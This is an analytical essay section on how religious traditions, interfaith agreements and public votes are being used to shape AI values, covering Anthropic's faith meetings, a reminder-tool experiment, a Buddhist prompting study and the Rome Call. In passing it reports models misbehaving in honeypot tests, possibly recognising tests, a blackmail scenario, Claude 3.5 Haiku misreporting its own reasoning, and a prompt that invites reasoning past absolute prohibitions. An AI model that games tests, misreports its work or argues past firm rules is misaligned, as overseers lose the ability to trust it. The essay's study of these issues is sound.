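The developer hopes that a great many such corrections will give the model a disposition, a settled tendency to respond well even to people whose situations appeared in no example. Anthropic has tested this hope and claims some success in *Teaching Claude why*. It reports that Claude misbehaved less often in honeypot tests, which offer a model a tempting chance to do wrong, after training on documents in keeping with the constitution, good sample answers to difficult questions, and a wide range of practice situations. On its alignment blog, Anthropic adds that the benefit of such documents lasted through later training.

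These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own model, and Claude may have recognised some of the honeypots as tests. An outsider can read the constitution and see whether Claude acts as it describes. But if Claude does, the outsider can't tell whether a given passage caused the good behaviour, and often Anthropic can't either.

### Who came to the meetings

The first meeting took place over two days in late March. About fifteen Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business attended, and the programme included a private dinner with senior researchers, according to a Washington Post report carried by Beliefnet (2026). They discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving or at risk, and whether an AI could be a "child of God", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. An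 anonymous participant quoted in Business Report (2026) said that most of the discussion time went to Anthropic's interpretability researchers. The participant also said that some staff did not want to rule out that they were making a creature to which they owed something, while others found that way of talking unhelpful.

Anthropic then invited people from other traditions. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that Jews, Hindus, Mormons, Sikhs and Greek Orthodox Christians attended a meeting in late April. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), published on 19 May, the company counted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups but did not name the groups. It said it would turn next to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions.

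At one meeting described in the Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* (2026), staff explained the models in everyday language and asked for comments, and the conversation ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should have chatbots. Jenna Nicholas, a Bahá'í and venture capitalist who attended in April, writes in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* that the group discussed how to train a model to reduce loneliness instead of deepening it. She was most struck by a story from another participant, a woman who had told Claude to take all the time it needed. Claude replied with something like gratitude for being allowed simply to be. The room went quiet at the story, and Nicholas heard in the reply what Sufis call the polishing of the heart. A sceptic would say that the training text contains thousands of grateful replies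 to kind remarks, and the anecdote isn't enough to decide between the two readings.

Participants disagree about what Anthropic wanted from them. In late September the New York Times reported that the company wanted to improve Claude's character and to persuade its guests to take seriously the possibility that Claude is conscious. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches AI ethics at Ben Gurion University, told The Indian Express (*Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*) that discussions about Claude's role in society drifted towards what would be good for Claude. He had the impression that Olah and his colleagues thought Claude was very probably conscious. Charles Camosy, a professor of medical humanities, said that nobody had pushed him towards any conclusion. Both accounts may be accurate, since people can hold a strong belief without pressing it on their guests.

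By Navon's account, when his hosts said that every laboratory was putting such systems to work and that they at least were being nice to theirs, he replied that this made them "nice slave owners". His objection requires only that Anthropic think Claude may be conscious. A company that thinks so needs some justification, beyond good treatment, for selling its models' labour. Camosy can avoid this problem because he concluded that today's models have no significant moral status.

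The meetings have not visibly changed the constitution. Anthropic published it two months before the first meeting, after asking people from various fields and traditions to comment on drafts. In May the company said only that the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains and the behaviour it tests. It did not identify any changes to the text, and no revision seems to have followed. Navon submitted a 35-page critique based on Jewish tradition, asking whose values the model's "human-like qualities" should reflect. Outsiders cannot tell whether the critique made a difference until a new version appears. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and attended in March, recalls that people in the room wondered what to do with the information they had gathered.

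### A reminder in the middle of a task

The meetings led to one experiment, which Anthropic describes in a single paragraph of its May post. In a session with scholars who study neuroscience and the formation of character, the discussion kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. A person under pressure may turn to a mentor, or to a sponsor, an experienced member of a recovery group whom a newcomer can phone before taking a drink. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a rough equivalent, a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments.

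The company says Claude called the tool just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When researchers built the tool into the steps by which Claude decides what to do, Claude misbehaved at "markedly lower rates" on several internal tests. Anthropic gives no rates, number of trials or description of the tests. It says it does not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from stopping to reflect. It promised to share more soon, but no further results appear to be public.

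Other researchers could separate the two explanations with a dummy tool that returns only "Continue when ready." If Claude did something harmful in 80 of 1,000 runs without any tool, 35 with the dummy and 30 with the real reminder, pausing would account for 45 of the 50 runs that went better, and the reminder's content for at most 5. If the figure with the dummy were 75 instead, the content would account for most of the improvement, and researchers would have good reason to test whether a verse from Proverbs works better than a line of the constitution.

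The improvement may also occur because a tool full of ethical advice makes a situation look like a test, as details of the blackmail scenario may have done for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers could look for the same "fake" and "fictional" patterns while the model reads the reminder, and check whether the improvement remains when they switch those patterns off.

A newcomer who calls his sponsor reaches another person, who knows him, may doubt his story and will be disappointed if he drinks. Even if the reminder works, the tool only gives Claude a summary of commitments it was already trained to have. It is more like a card in an accountant's wallet that reads "Remember your professional oath", which may help her but which few people would call a conscience.

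### Buddhist principles in a prompt

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* that people will not be able to control a very capable AI system with external rules, so its way of seeing the world should make it considerate. They take four principles from Buddhism. Mindfulness is continuous awareness of one's own mental processes. Emptiness is the view that beliefs and goals are provisional and have no fixed essence. Non-duality is the view that there is no ultimate boundary between oneself and others. Boundless care is equal concern for every being.

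They eventually want developers to build these principles into a model's design or training. In a simpler pilot experiment, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a collection of potentially harmful prompts. They submitted each request seven times, once unchanged and six times with added instructions. GPT-4o also scored the answers out of 100.

| Added instructions | Mean score | Gain |
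|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness: treat rules and beliefs as provisional | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| Prior relaxation: first list your biases, possible harms and the limits of your knowledge | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness: watch for harmful impulses and correct them | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality: treat everyone's well-being as connected | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care: put the relief of suffering first | 71.6 | 12.2 |
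| All four principles together | 74.7 | 15.3 |

All the gains except the one for emptiness were statistically significant. The combined prompt had an effect size d of 0.96, which is large by the usual conventions. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

The marking scheme makes the result hard to interpret. Harmfulness counted for 20 per cent of the score, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together counted for 40. Laukkonen and colleagues also told the grader to prefer depth and empathy to "just simple refusals". When a student asked for help cheating in a test, the unprompted model replied, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." This reply is safe but would lose marks. The prompts also asked for compassion and honesty about uncertainty, and the grader awarded marks for both.

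That probably does not explain the whole gain. If the marks for wisdom, empathy and guidance were the only ones that rose, they would have had to rise by about 38 points on average to lift the total by 15.3. The answers also differ in substance in at least one example, where the models were asked for the easiest way to impugn somebody's character. The unprompted model gave some advice on doing it, while the model with all four principles suggested talking to the person instead.

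It is less clear whether Buddhism caused the improvement. The instructions for prior relaxation consist mostly of questions that any teacher of professional ethics might ask, and they produced over three-fifths of the combined gain. The experiment did not test an equally long and serious prompt from another source, such as a nursing code or the Sermon on the Mount. It also used only one model, which judged its own answers, and newer models may respond differently.

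A later version of the paper adds a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Laukkonen and colleagues report that contemplative prompts raised cooperation with an effect size above 7. An effect that large means the model behaved almost uniformly within each condition, which is unsurprising after an instruction to stop separating self from other. It is little evidence of how wise the cooperation was. Over ten rounds against an opponent who always betrays, a player who always cooperates gets 0 points and the opponent gets 50. A family using a model to negotiate with an insurer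 wouldn't want it to treat the two sides as one.

Emptiness raises a more serious difficulty because the prompt told the model to treat its constitution's directives as "contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". This might help in the case of the woman whose father has dementia. But if somebody wants to culture anthrax and tells a moving story about vaccines, the same instruction encourages the model to reason its way past the rule against helping, which Anthropic's absolute prohibitions are meant to prevent.

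Buddhists have not usually relied on insight alone. A fully ordained Theravada monk undertakes 227 rules, recites them with his fellow monks every fortnight and confesses when he breaks one. Laukkonen and colleagues write that in Buddhist ethics good conduct comes from ways of seeing and not from rigid rules, and the four principles leave out these monastic rules and practices. A developer who wanted to borrow more of the tradition might start with regular confession to others who know the rules, which resembles an outside audit.

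### What a faith group can measure

Religious organisations can also judge models without an invitation from developers. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, helped create the Flourishing AI benchmark, which scores models' answers to a set of questions. According to *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), the benchmark covers seven parts of a good life. Six come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial and material stability. The creators added faith and spirituality because these are central to the lives of millions of people.

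The benchmark can show that one model gives better advice about debt or marriage than another, at least in the opinion of its graders. Anyone with access to the models can repeat the comparison without knowing how they work. But it cannot show whether the people who receive the advice flourish. A model may give a man good advice about making friends while he stays at home every evening to talk to it. To find out whether users flourish, Gloo would have to follow them for months and compare them with similar people who did not use the model.

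Scores for faith also depend on when a model ought to mention God. If a user asks how to cope with a bereavement, a suggestion of prayer may console some people and offend others. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities surveyed 1,125 American adults about when they expected religion to come up, collecting ten ratings from each. They also tested 27 models on 150 questions on topics such as grief, marriage and addiction. They argue that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. This is a sensible aim, but a model tuned to these ratings would learn American expectations, which may not suit users in Lagos or Prague.

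A group with a definite creed can set a narrower test. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, scores chatbots for "theological reliability". According to Quartz, one evaluation found that Claude steered users away from Christianity and that DeepSeek, a model from a country with an officially atheist government, scored highest. An evangelical parent may find the ranking useful, but it reveals little about moral formation, since DeepSeek's developers presumably did not try to make it Christian.

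### Does advice about persons carry over?

Anthropic calls its research on Claude's character "moral formation", a term for shaping a person's character through practice, example and correction. Kelly Chapman, who grew up in a strict Christian sect, objects to borrowing the idea for AI. In *Manufacturing Virtue*, Chapman (2026) recalls that members of her church had to wear long skirts, grow their hair and use the right words. They called the result love, but the rules taught her how to act like a good Christian and not necessarily how to be one. She argues that Christian love begins with God's undeserved love for people, so nobody can produce it on demand or detect it from behaviour alone. In her view, asking Christians to make a machine moral for the sake of alignment means asking them to treat their faith as a technology.

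If she is right, Anthropic can never know that Claude is virtuous. But parents can't directly observe a child's motives either, and a hospital that uses a model mostly needs it to behave well. Her objection therefore counts against the company's larger ambition, to make Claude "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", but not against the smaller one of safe conduct. Her childhood suggests a risk to the smaller ambition too, because people who are rewarded for the outward signs of goodness learn to produce those signs. A model rewarded for an empathetic tone may learn only the tone, as GPT-4o perhaps did, and a developer who cannot inspect its dispositions will find it hard to tell whether it has learned anything more.

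Some methods of forming people have no clear equivalent in training. An apprentice nurse who is rough with a patient sees him wince, feels ashamed and remembers it the next day. What a model learns from a bad answer in training does not depend on seeing anyone hurt. A confessor or spiritual director relies on people to report their thoughts honestly, but Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 in an addition when it had not. A bad habit also reaches more people in a model than in a nurse, because it affects every conversation at once, while hers affects only her own patients until a colleague speaks to her.

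Engineers have also found methods that no teacher of virtue would have proposed. At one stage, nearly all of Anthropic's training in harmlessness took the form of plain conversations. Its researchers added descriptions of tools that were no use for the user's request, and varied the general instructions. According to Anthropic, this substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests where the model acts on its own. Although the method resembles giving a student practice in varied surroundings, nobody expects a student to become more honest because there are unused objects in the room.

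The traditions are more useful as a source of ideas to test. Spiritual writers have long warned that a good adviser must be able to disappoint the person seeking advice. Anthropic wants to know how a model's character can resist sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Its researchers could write training examples in the manner of a frank spiritual director, then have users insist on a false claim five times and count how often the model gives in. If it gives in less often than it did before this training, the advice has carried over to that extent, regardless of what is happening inside the model.

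To use such advice, a developer has to separate it from the life around it, which worries the anthropologist Webb Keane. He told the Associated Press, in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), that the common idea of religion as a rule book comes from scriptural religions, ultimately Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company looking for moral principles will favour traditions that state them and distort those that consist more of ritual and relationships. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views, but an average may be a view that nobody holds. For example, Muslims traditionally abstain from wine and Catholics consecrate it at Mass, so advice to drink a small amount would reflect neither tradition. Paolo Carozza, a member of Meta's independent Oversight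 Board, has a related concern, quoted in the Korea Times. He fears that combining traditions inside a model will make them all alike, whereas traditions that meet in ordinary life change one another gradually.

Anthropic says it wants Claude to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor" rather than align with any one tradition. In principle, this avoids averaging the traditions together. A model could tell a Catholic couple what their Church teaches about IVF and a Jewish couple what various rabbis have ruled. It still has to decide how to answer a couple who don't say what they believe.

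### Véliz, Green and the charge of ethics washing

Ethics washing means appearing to care about morality to protect a reputation. Some of the Christians who came in March had a similar suspicion at first, wondering whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, Green says in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?* The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and technology executives close to President Trump accused it of lobbying for rules that would hurt smaller companies. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, told The Indian Express that some leaders of large tech companies use religious language to attract attention and investment. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

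Green rejects the charge. He told Scientific American that the company's interest was sincere as far as he could tell, and that religious thinkers would quickly notice a pretence and make the company regret it. He had met the staff and heard their questions, so his opinion deserves some weight. He also grants that the staff have blind spots, and gives this as the reason for inviting outsiders.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks sincerity may be the wrong thing to discuss. She would look at whether a company acts ethically, whatever it intends, and at what its business model encourages. Green's reply doesn't address this point. Suppose several traditions advise Anthropic to have Claude end long conversations with lonely users at midnight and suggest that they ring a friend. The researchers may sincerely agree. But if the company would lose a tenth of its subscribers, somebody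 else will probably make the decision with no theologian present.

Anthropic could supply the evidence that Véliz's test requires. Under the adopt-or-explain rule that the President's Commission wanted for gene splicing, the company would publish each piece of advice with its decision and reasons, and let the advisers say whether it had understood them. It would not have to follow a rabbi's or priest's advice, but outsiders could see how often it accepted advice that cost it money.

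Véliz also worries that religious language makes people tribal and gives leaders more power over their followers. According to the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, Anthropic gave some participants bound copies of the constitution, and several thought the design was meant to look like scripture. The copies may simply have been well printed, but a company that wants criticism of a document does better to hand it out in a form that people feel free to write on.

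### What users should remain able to do

The Cosmos Institute accepts that Anthropic takes shaping Claude's character seriously, but complains that the company has no comparable account of how Claude shapes its users. Someone who brings a half-formed problem to a model gets a well-framed answer before she has decided what matters to her. Each time, she misses a little of the practice through which people learn to judge. The better the model gets, the more reasonable it seems to defer to it. The traditions represented at the meetings all had long experience of shaping people's character, but the Institute says Anthropic never asked the participants what Claude's users should remain able to do.

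When the Institute's writer put the question to Anthropic, co-founder Jack Clark said the company had not measured whether people think better after they stop using Claude. He suggested that Claude could prompt people to develop their own views and sometimes send them back to a diary, a friend or their family. Chloe Lubinski, who leads the work with the traditions, called the question vital but thought institutions across society should answer it. Neither gave the company a standard for deciding when Claude's help replaces a person's own thinking.

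Lubinski has a point, since few people would want a software company to decide what an educated person is. The Institute replies that Anthropic's own pluralism commits it to something narrower. A company that refuses to prescribe the good life, and instead lets people choose among many ways of life, has to protect their ability to choose. The argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves open which abilities need protecting. Hardly anyone is worse off for letting a machine convert ounces into grams, but a rabbinical student who lets it reconstruct every argument in the Talmud may pass his examinations without becoming a rabbi whom anyone should consult.

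His teachers know which abilities he needs and could find out whether he is keeping them. They might let twenty of forty students prepare with a model for a term, then have all forty study an unfamiliar page with a partner and without the model. If the twenty follow the argument as well as the others, the model has helped them or at least done no harm. If they do worse, the school can change how students use it, for instance by letting them consult it only after writing out their own argument. The school would not need Anthropic's permission or any knowledge of how Claude works internally.

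## Looking for shared values: interfaith agreements and public votes

A couple who ask a chatbot about IVF without mentioning their beliefs will still get an answer that reflects somebody's values. A Catholic bishop, an Orthodox rabbi and a secular fertility doctor would each want a different answer. The model could list all three views and let the couple choose, but the bishop would object that this treats a moral question as a matter of taste. If it refused to discuss IVF, the couple would lose information they may need. The developer therefore has to choose, and Leo XIV's warning about a morality determined by a few applies to considerate developers as well as careless ones.

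Anthropic brought more people into the choice by meeting privately with religious groups. But most people affected by its decisions don't belong to a group it invited, and those who do rarely chose the person who spoke for them. Religious leaders can reach more people by agreeing on a text and asking developers to follow it, or developers can ask the public directly.

### Rawls, Habermas and Gabriel

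The American philosopher John Rawls asked in *Political Liberalism* (1993) how people with irreconcilable beliefs could live under the same laws without one side merely putting up with the other. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rules for different moral or religious reasons. A Baptist may support religious freedom because she thinks God does not value forced worship, and an atheist because he thinks the state should not interfere with anyone's opinions. Rawls contrasted this with a truce like the one after the Reformation, when many Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only because neither side could win, and would have stopped if they had become strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus follow the rule even when they could break it with impunity, because they believe it is right.

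Such a consensus would let a developer adopt the shared rule without deciding whose reasons were correct. But Rawls included only "reasonable" views, whose holders are willing to live on fair terms with people who disagree. Critics object that this settles much of the argument in advance by leaving out those who disagree most. Rawls was also thinking of the basic institutions of a democratic country, whose citizens have usually had generations to get used to one another, while a chatbot's users in Lagos, Prague and Jakarta have not.

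Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, was concerned with how religious arguments should enter politics. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006) he proposed that citizens may argue in religious terms in newspapers and public meetings, but that parliaments, courts and ministries should act only on reasons that every citizen can follow. Someone therefore has to translate religious arguments into such reasons. His best-known example is the translation of the biblical teaching that God made human beings in his image into the secular idea that everyone has equal dignity. Habermas wanted secular citizens to help with the translation and to allow that religious claims might contain truth, so that believers did not have to do all the work.

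Translating a religious rule into secular language can leave out the reason that mattered. "Your servants must rest on the Sabbath, because God commanded it" might become "workers need time off", and an employer could then ask whether two free afternoons would do instead. A rabbi would say no, but he couldn't justify that answer from the translated sentence.

Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind applied this kind of thinking to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their disagreements, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in. Even if someone found it, in his view, everyone who believed something else would feel it was being imposed on them. He discussed several ways to find fair principles, including starting from values that already have wide support, such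 as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and combining people's opinions by a vote.

One objection to Gabriel's approach is that no procedure is morally neutral. Giving everyone one vote assumes that a bishop's opinion about IVF should count for no more than a teenager's, and it leaves out the children who will be born. A fair vote can also produce a cruel rule. A weaker version of Gabriel's approach is still defensible, because people who would never accept each other's whole morality may still accept a vote. But somebody has to decide who votes, on what, and how to count the result, and these choices matter a great deal.

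### The Rome Call

On 28 February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Vatican on bioethics, signed a short statement of principles with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian innovation ministry. Fortune (2020) reported that Google, Amazon and Facebook were absent. Muslim and Jewish leaders joined in January 2023, according to IBM (2024), and leaders of Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian, Bahá'í and other communities signed in Hiroshima in July 2024.

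The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. It never mentions God and relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which it quotes on dignity, conscience and discrimination, though a Catholic would recognise "our common and shared home" from Pope Francis's teaching on the environment. Its drafters had in effect translated religious ideas into secular language, as Habermas proposed, before any other religion joined, which must have made it easier for a Buddhist or a Zoroastrian to sign.

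Some of the principles hardly limit anyone. Under the reliability principle, AI systems "must be able to work reliably", which no company has ever disputed. The transparency principle has two versions. In the original text, AI systems must "in principle" be explainable. A developer could take this to mean that an explanation has to be possible in theory, and keep selling a model that nobody can explain today. In the shorter version on the campaign's website, the Rome Call's *The call*, AI systems "must be understandable to all", a requirement that large language models clearly do not meet. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) prints both versions, so the religious leaders in Hiroshima signed a programme that can be read as either permitting or forbidding opaque models.

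The two versions also differ on commitment. In 2020 the sponsors expressed a "desire to work together" to promote the principles, while in the website version the signatories commit to following them. Neither version sets up a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the principles. Under the Call, a customer who thought Microsoft had broken the principle of impartiality could complain only to Microsoft.

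The accountability principle is the most usable of the six in the short version. It requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does, which is close to the rule that a named person must answer for every automated refusal. But it does not specify whether that person is a programmer, a manager or the customer, so a software firm and a hospital could both sign the Call and each assume the other is responsible.

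It is hard to tell whether the Call has changed what any company does. IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics* reports that an ethics board oversees the company's AI development and that IBM's tools help customers govern their own. IBM had published its own principles for trust and transparency in 2018, two years before it signed the Call, so it may well have done the same without the Vatican.

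At Hiroshima, the organisers claimed that the Rome Call is "representative of most people on the planet" because 85 per cent of the world's people identify with a religious tradition and leaders of all the major religions have signed it (Vatican, *AI Ethics for Peace*, 2024). This doesn't follow, because no one can sign for all Sunni Muslims or all Buddhists. A Hindu shopkeeper in Pune did not choose the Hindu signatory and has probably never heard of him. The signatures show that prominent people in many traditions found nothing in the text to object to, which is worth knowing, but they don't show that several billion people consented to it.

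### The Faith-AI Covenant

A newer project, the Faith-AI Covenant, has brought religious leaders together with some of the companies that train the most capable models. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, held the project's first roundtable in New York in April 2026. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic attended. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*, the Alliance was set up in 2018 to involve religious leaders in work on extremism, trafficking and child protection. Its partner is Precognition, a technology firm run by Joanna Shields, who worked for Google and Facebook before going into British politics.

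The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press report, lists Hindu, Bahá'í, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint representatives at that meeting. Shields said she wanted companies to eventually abide by a "set of norms or principles". Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, warned that "religious communities see priorities differently". Differing priorities may be a bigger obstacle than open disagreement. A Sikh organisation worried about surveillance and a Latter-day Saint worried about prayer may accept each other's demands and still argue about which one a company should address first.

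The organisers have moved more slowly than they planned. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* reported that they expected to visit six more cities in 2026. They met in Paris in June and in Nairobi on 13 October, and Al Bayan's *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة "ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) announced a fourth roundtable in Singapore for 4 December. The launch is now due in Abu Dhabi in 2027. The organisers do not seem to have published any agreed text yet. WAM's *Faith-AI Covenant Nairobi Roundtable addresses human dignity, youth resilience, African voices* (2026) describes the goal as principles and "voluntary commitments", so companies will be free to ignore the result.

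The Nairobi meeting shows how much the organiser of a discussion can influence its topics. WAM, the state news agency of the United Arab Emirates, reports that the Covenant draws on the Emirati model of investing heavily in AI while promoting religious moderation. Participants spent much of the day on extremism, including tools that can translate recruitment material into Swahili and Somali. Kenyans have good reason to care about extremism, but a government that invests in AI and worries about militants may prefer that topic to surveillance or the concentration of power, neither of which appears in WAM's account.

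It also matters which groups are missing. The Standard's *Why faith leaders must be at the table*, a Kenyan opinion piece that supports the Covenant, argues that AI developers' training data rarely covers African traditional religions adequately. WAM's list of those present in Nairobi names Christian, Muslim and interfaith networks. Any followers of traditional religions who attended presumably did so as part of an interfaith network, which would make it harder for them to object to being overlooked.

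Two American critics think the whole exercise asks the wrong question. Rumman Chowdhury, US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told the Associated Press that it was "at best" a distraction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that people who discuss how to make these systems good have already accepted that somebody will build them. Shields more or less confirmed Baker's point in Nairobi when she said the Covenant's purpose was not to slow innovation. A leader who wants the companies to stop, as many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence do, can attend a roundtable but will find it hard to get this on the agenda.

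The Covenant could still produce something definite if its organisers kept to a narrow topic. For example, a company could promise to test a new model before offering it in Kenya. It would ask the model 500 questions about martyrdom, revenge and religious duty in Swahili and Somali, have local imams and pastors mark the answers, and publish the marks. The clergy would not need to know how the model works. Anyone could check whether the company had kept its promise, which would make even a voluntary promise more valuable than a compulsory one that nobody could check.

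### What gets lost in a common draft

The G20 Interfaith Forum, a network of scholars and religious groups that follows the meetings of the world's largest economies, has gone into much more detail. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), a discussion paper drafted for the forum, sets out the concerns of ten religious traditions and groupings and makes recommendations to G20 governments. Some are specific enough to write into law. The paper recommends that governments deny AI systems legal personality, hold the firms that develop and deploy them responsible for harm, and ban autonomous weapons. It also recommends that companies verify that a system is safe and beneficial for young people before deploying it widely. Other recommendations are closer in style to the Rome Call, such as the request that companies "prioritize AI development that supports human flourishing".

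The paper prints the separate concerns next to the joint recommendations, so a reader can see which concerns were left out. Yaqub Chaudhary, a Muslim scholar at Cambridge, wants individuals and communities to keep a right to refuse AI. Many Buddhists want laws that protect human attention. The scholar David Zvi Kalman thinks the most distinctive Jewish contribution will come from communal practices, such as limiting technology on the Sabbath. None of these appears among the recommendations to governments, which are mostly what a secular human rights organisation might have proposed: religious freedom, child safety, accountability and a fair share for poorer countries.

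The omission of Chaudhary's proposal is a loss. It would have given an Amish woman whose hospital uses a model to rank callers the right to speak to a person on the telephone, which she now lacks. It doesn't depend on a particular theology, and would help an atheist who distrusts software as much as a Muslim. Nobody seems to have rejected it. It may have dropped out only because just one of the traditions in the paper had put it that way, which is a poor test of whether a proposal is good.

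One recommendation has the opposite problem, because it assumes more agreement than exists. Richardson wants religious communities to develop benchmarks that require models to answer questions about a religion "from the consensus of their adherents" and then invite the user to consider other views. This is fair to a Catholic who asks what Catholics believe about the Eucharist. But Auerbach and the Chazon Ish never agreed about electricity, so a model that reported a consensus would have to invent one. The rule is worse for small groups that the majority disowns. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, but most Muslim authorities say they are not, so a model that reported the consensus could tell an Ahmadi teenager who asked about his own religion that he is not a Muslim.

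The paper is not binding. It began as a draft for a meeting at Georgetown University in May, and the writers planned to revise it for the forum's gathering in Salt Lake City in October. The lead writers included a member of the Future of Life Institute. The contributors were mostly individual scholars and officials, and for several traditions they had no formal statement to rely on. The paper is therefore better described as informed advice about what religious people want than as an agreement among religions.

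### Does wider agreement cost content?

A text is likely to get vaguer as more people have to approve it. Suppose drafters propose twenty clauses, every religion can veto any clause, and each religion has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given clause. With three religions, about 15 clauses survive (20 × 0.9³). With eleven, the number at Hiroshima, only about 6 survive (20 × 0.9¹¹). Real religions do not decide independently, since nearly all of them will accept a clause against enslaving people and argue over one about embryos. Still, the calculation shows how quickly small disagreements can shrink a text when everyone has a veto.

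| Text | Who agreed to it | Most definite demand | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call (2020) | Five institutions at first, later leaders of many religions | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does | The signatories, by their own promise |
| Faith-AI Covenant (in preparation) | Nobody yet | None yet | Nobody, and commitments will be voluntary |
| Interfaith Forum paper (2026) | Its writers and contributors | No legal personality for AI, and a ban on autonomous weapons | Nobody |
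| Rome Declaration (2026) | Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former heads of government | No automated system may take the final decision to use a nuclear weapon | Nobody, though it asks for a treaty |

The Rome Call does not fit this expectation. Its six principles had the same wording in 2024 as in 2020, although the Call had many more signatories by then. The newcomers signed a finished text, so nothing was lost in bargaining, and the text was already so general that few could have wanted to remove a clause. The Call shows only that a vague statement can attract more signatures without becoming vaguer.

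Richardson's paper contains some evidence on the other side. The Article 18 Alliance, a coalition of 38 countries that promotes religious freedom, issued a statement in 2025 asking governments and companies to monitor harmful AI outputs with early-warning systems and to keep AI from being used against vulnerable communities. Only 12 members signed it, and the United States, whose State Department supports the Alliance, was not among them. It seems that the statement's specific requests put members off, but the other 26 may have had reasons unrelated to its content, such as not wanting to sign anything about AI that year.

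The declaration in the last row of the table, which is unrelated to the Rome Call despite its name, is the strongest evidence that a broad group can agree on something precise. Valledaostaglocal.it's *Roma firma la pace del futuro* (2026) reports that Nobel laureates, AI experts, religious leaders and former heads of government signed it in Rome on 16 July 2026. They agreed that nobody should ever leave the final decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. A general can tell exactly what this forbids, and the rule would hold whatever researchers discovered about how the system works internally. The signatories are less precise when they ask governments for a treaty against "irresponsible" integration of AI into nuclear command, which a state could sign while still describing its own system as responsible.

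None of those who signed had to give anything up, since former presidents don't command missiles and no religion's customs require automatic launches. Including a wider range of signatories seems to weaken an agreement's content mainly when they would have to change what they do themselves. Microsoft could easily sign a sentence about fairness, but it would have thought much longer about promising to withdraw any model whose refusals affected one religious group twice as often as another. A short agreement about one act, signed by those able to commit it, would therefore be more useful than a long one about everything, even if only four companies signed.

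### A thousand Americans write a constitution

Leaders may also misjudge what their members want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, instead asked about a thousand American adults to help choose the rules for a chatbot. The group roughly matched the US population in age, sex, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

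The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements, such as "The AI should always tell the truth", by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to one another, which prevents both quarrels and persuasion. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The researchers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant or repetitive, merged similar ones, and rewrote those with wide support as instructions for training. They then used the same method to train one small model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own.

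About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities, and more often said what the model should do than what it should avoid. The models trained on the two constitutions did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a standard test covering nine kinds of social difference, including religion. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to recast the question in positive terms where the other model would refuse.

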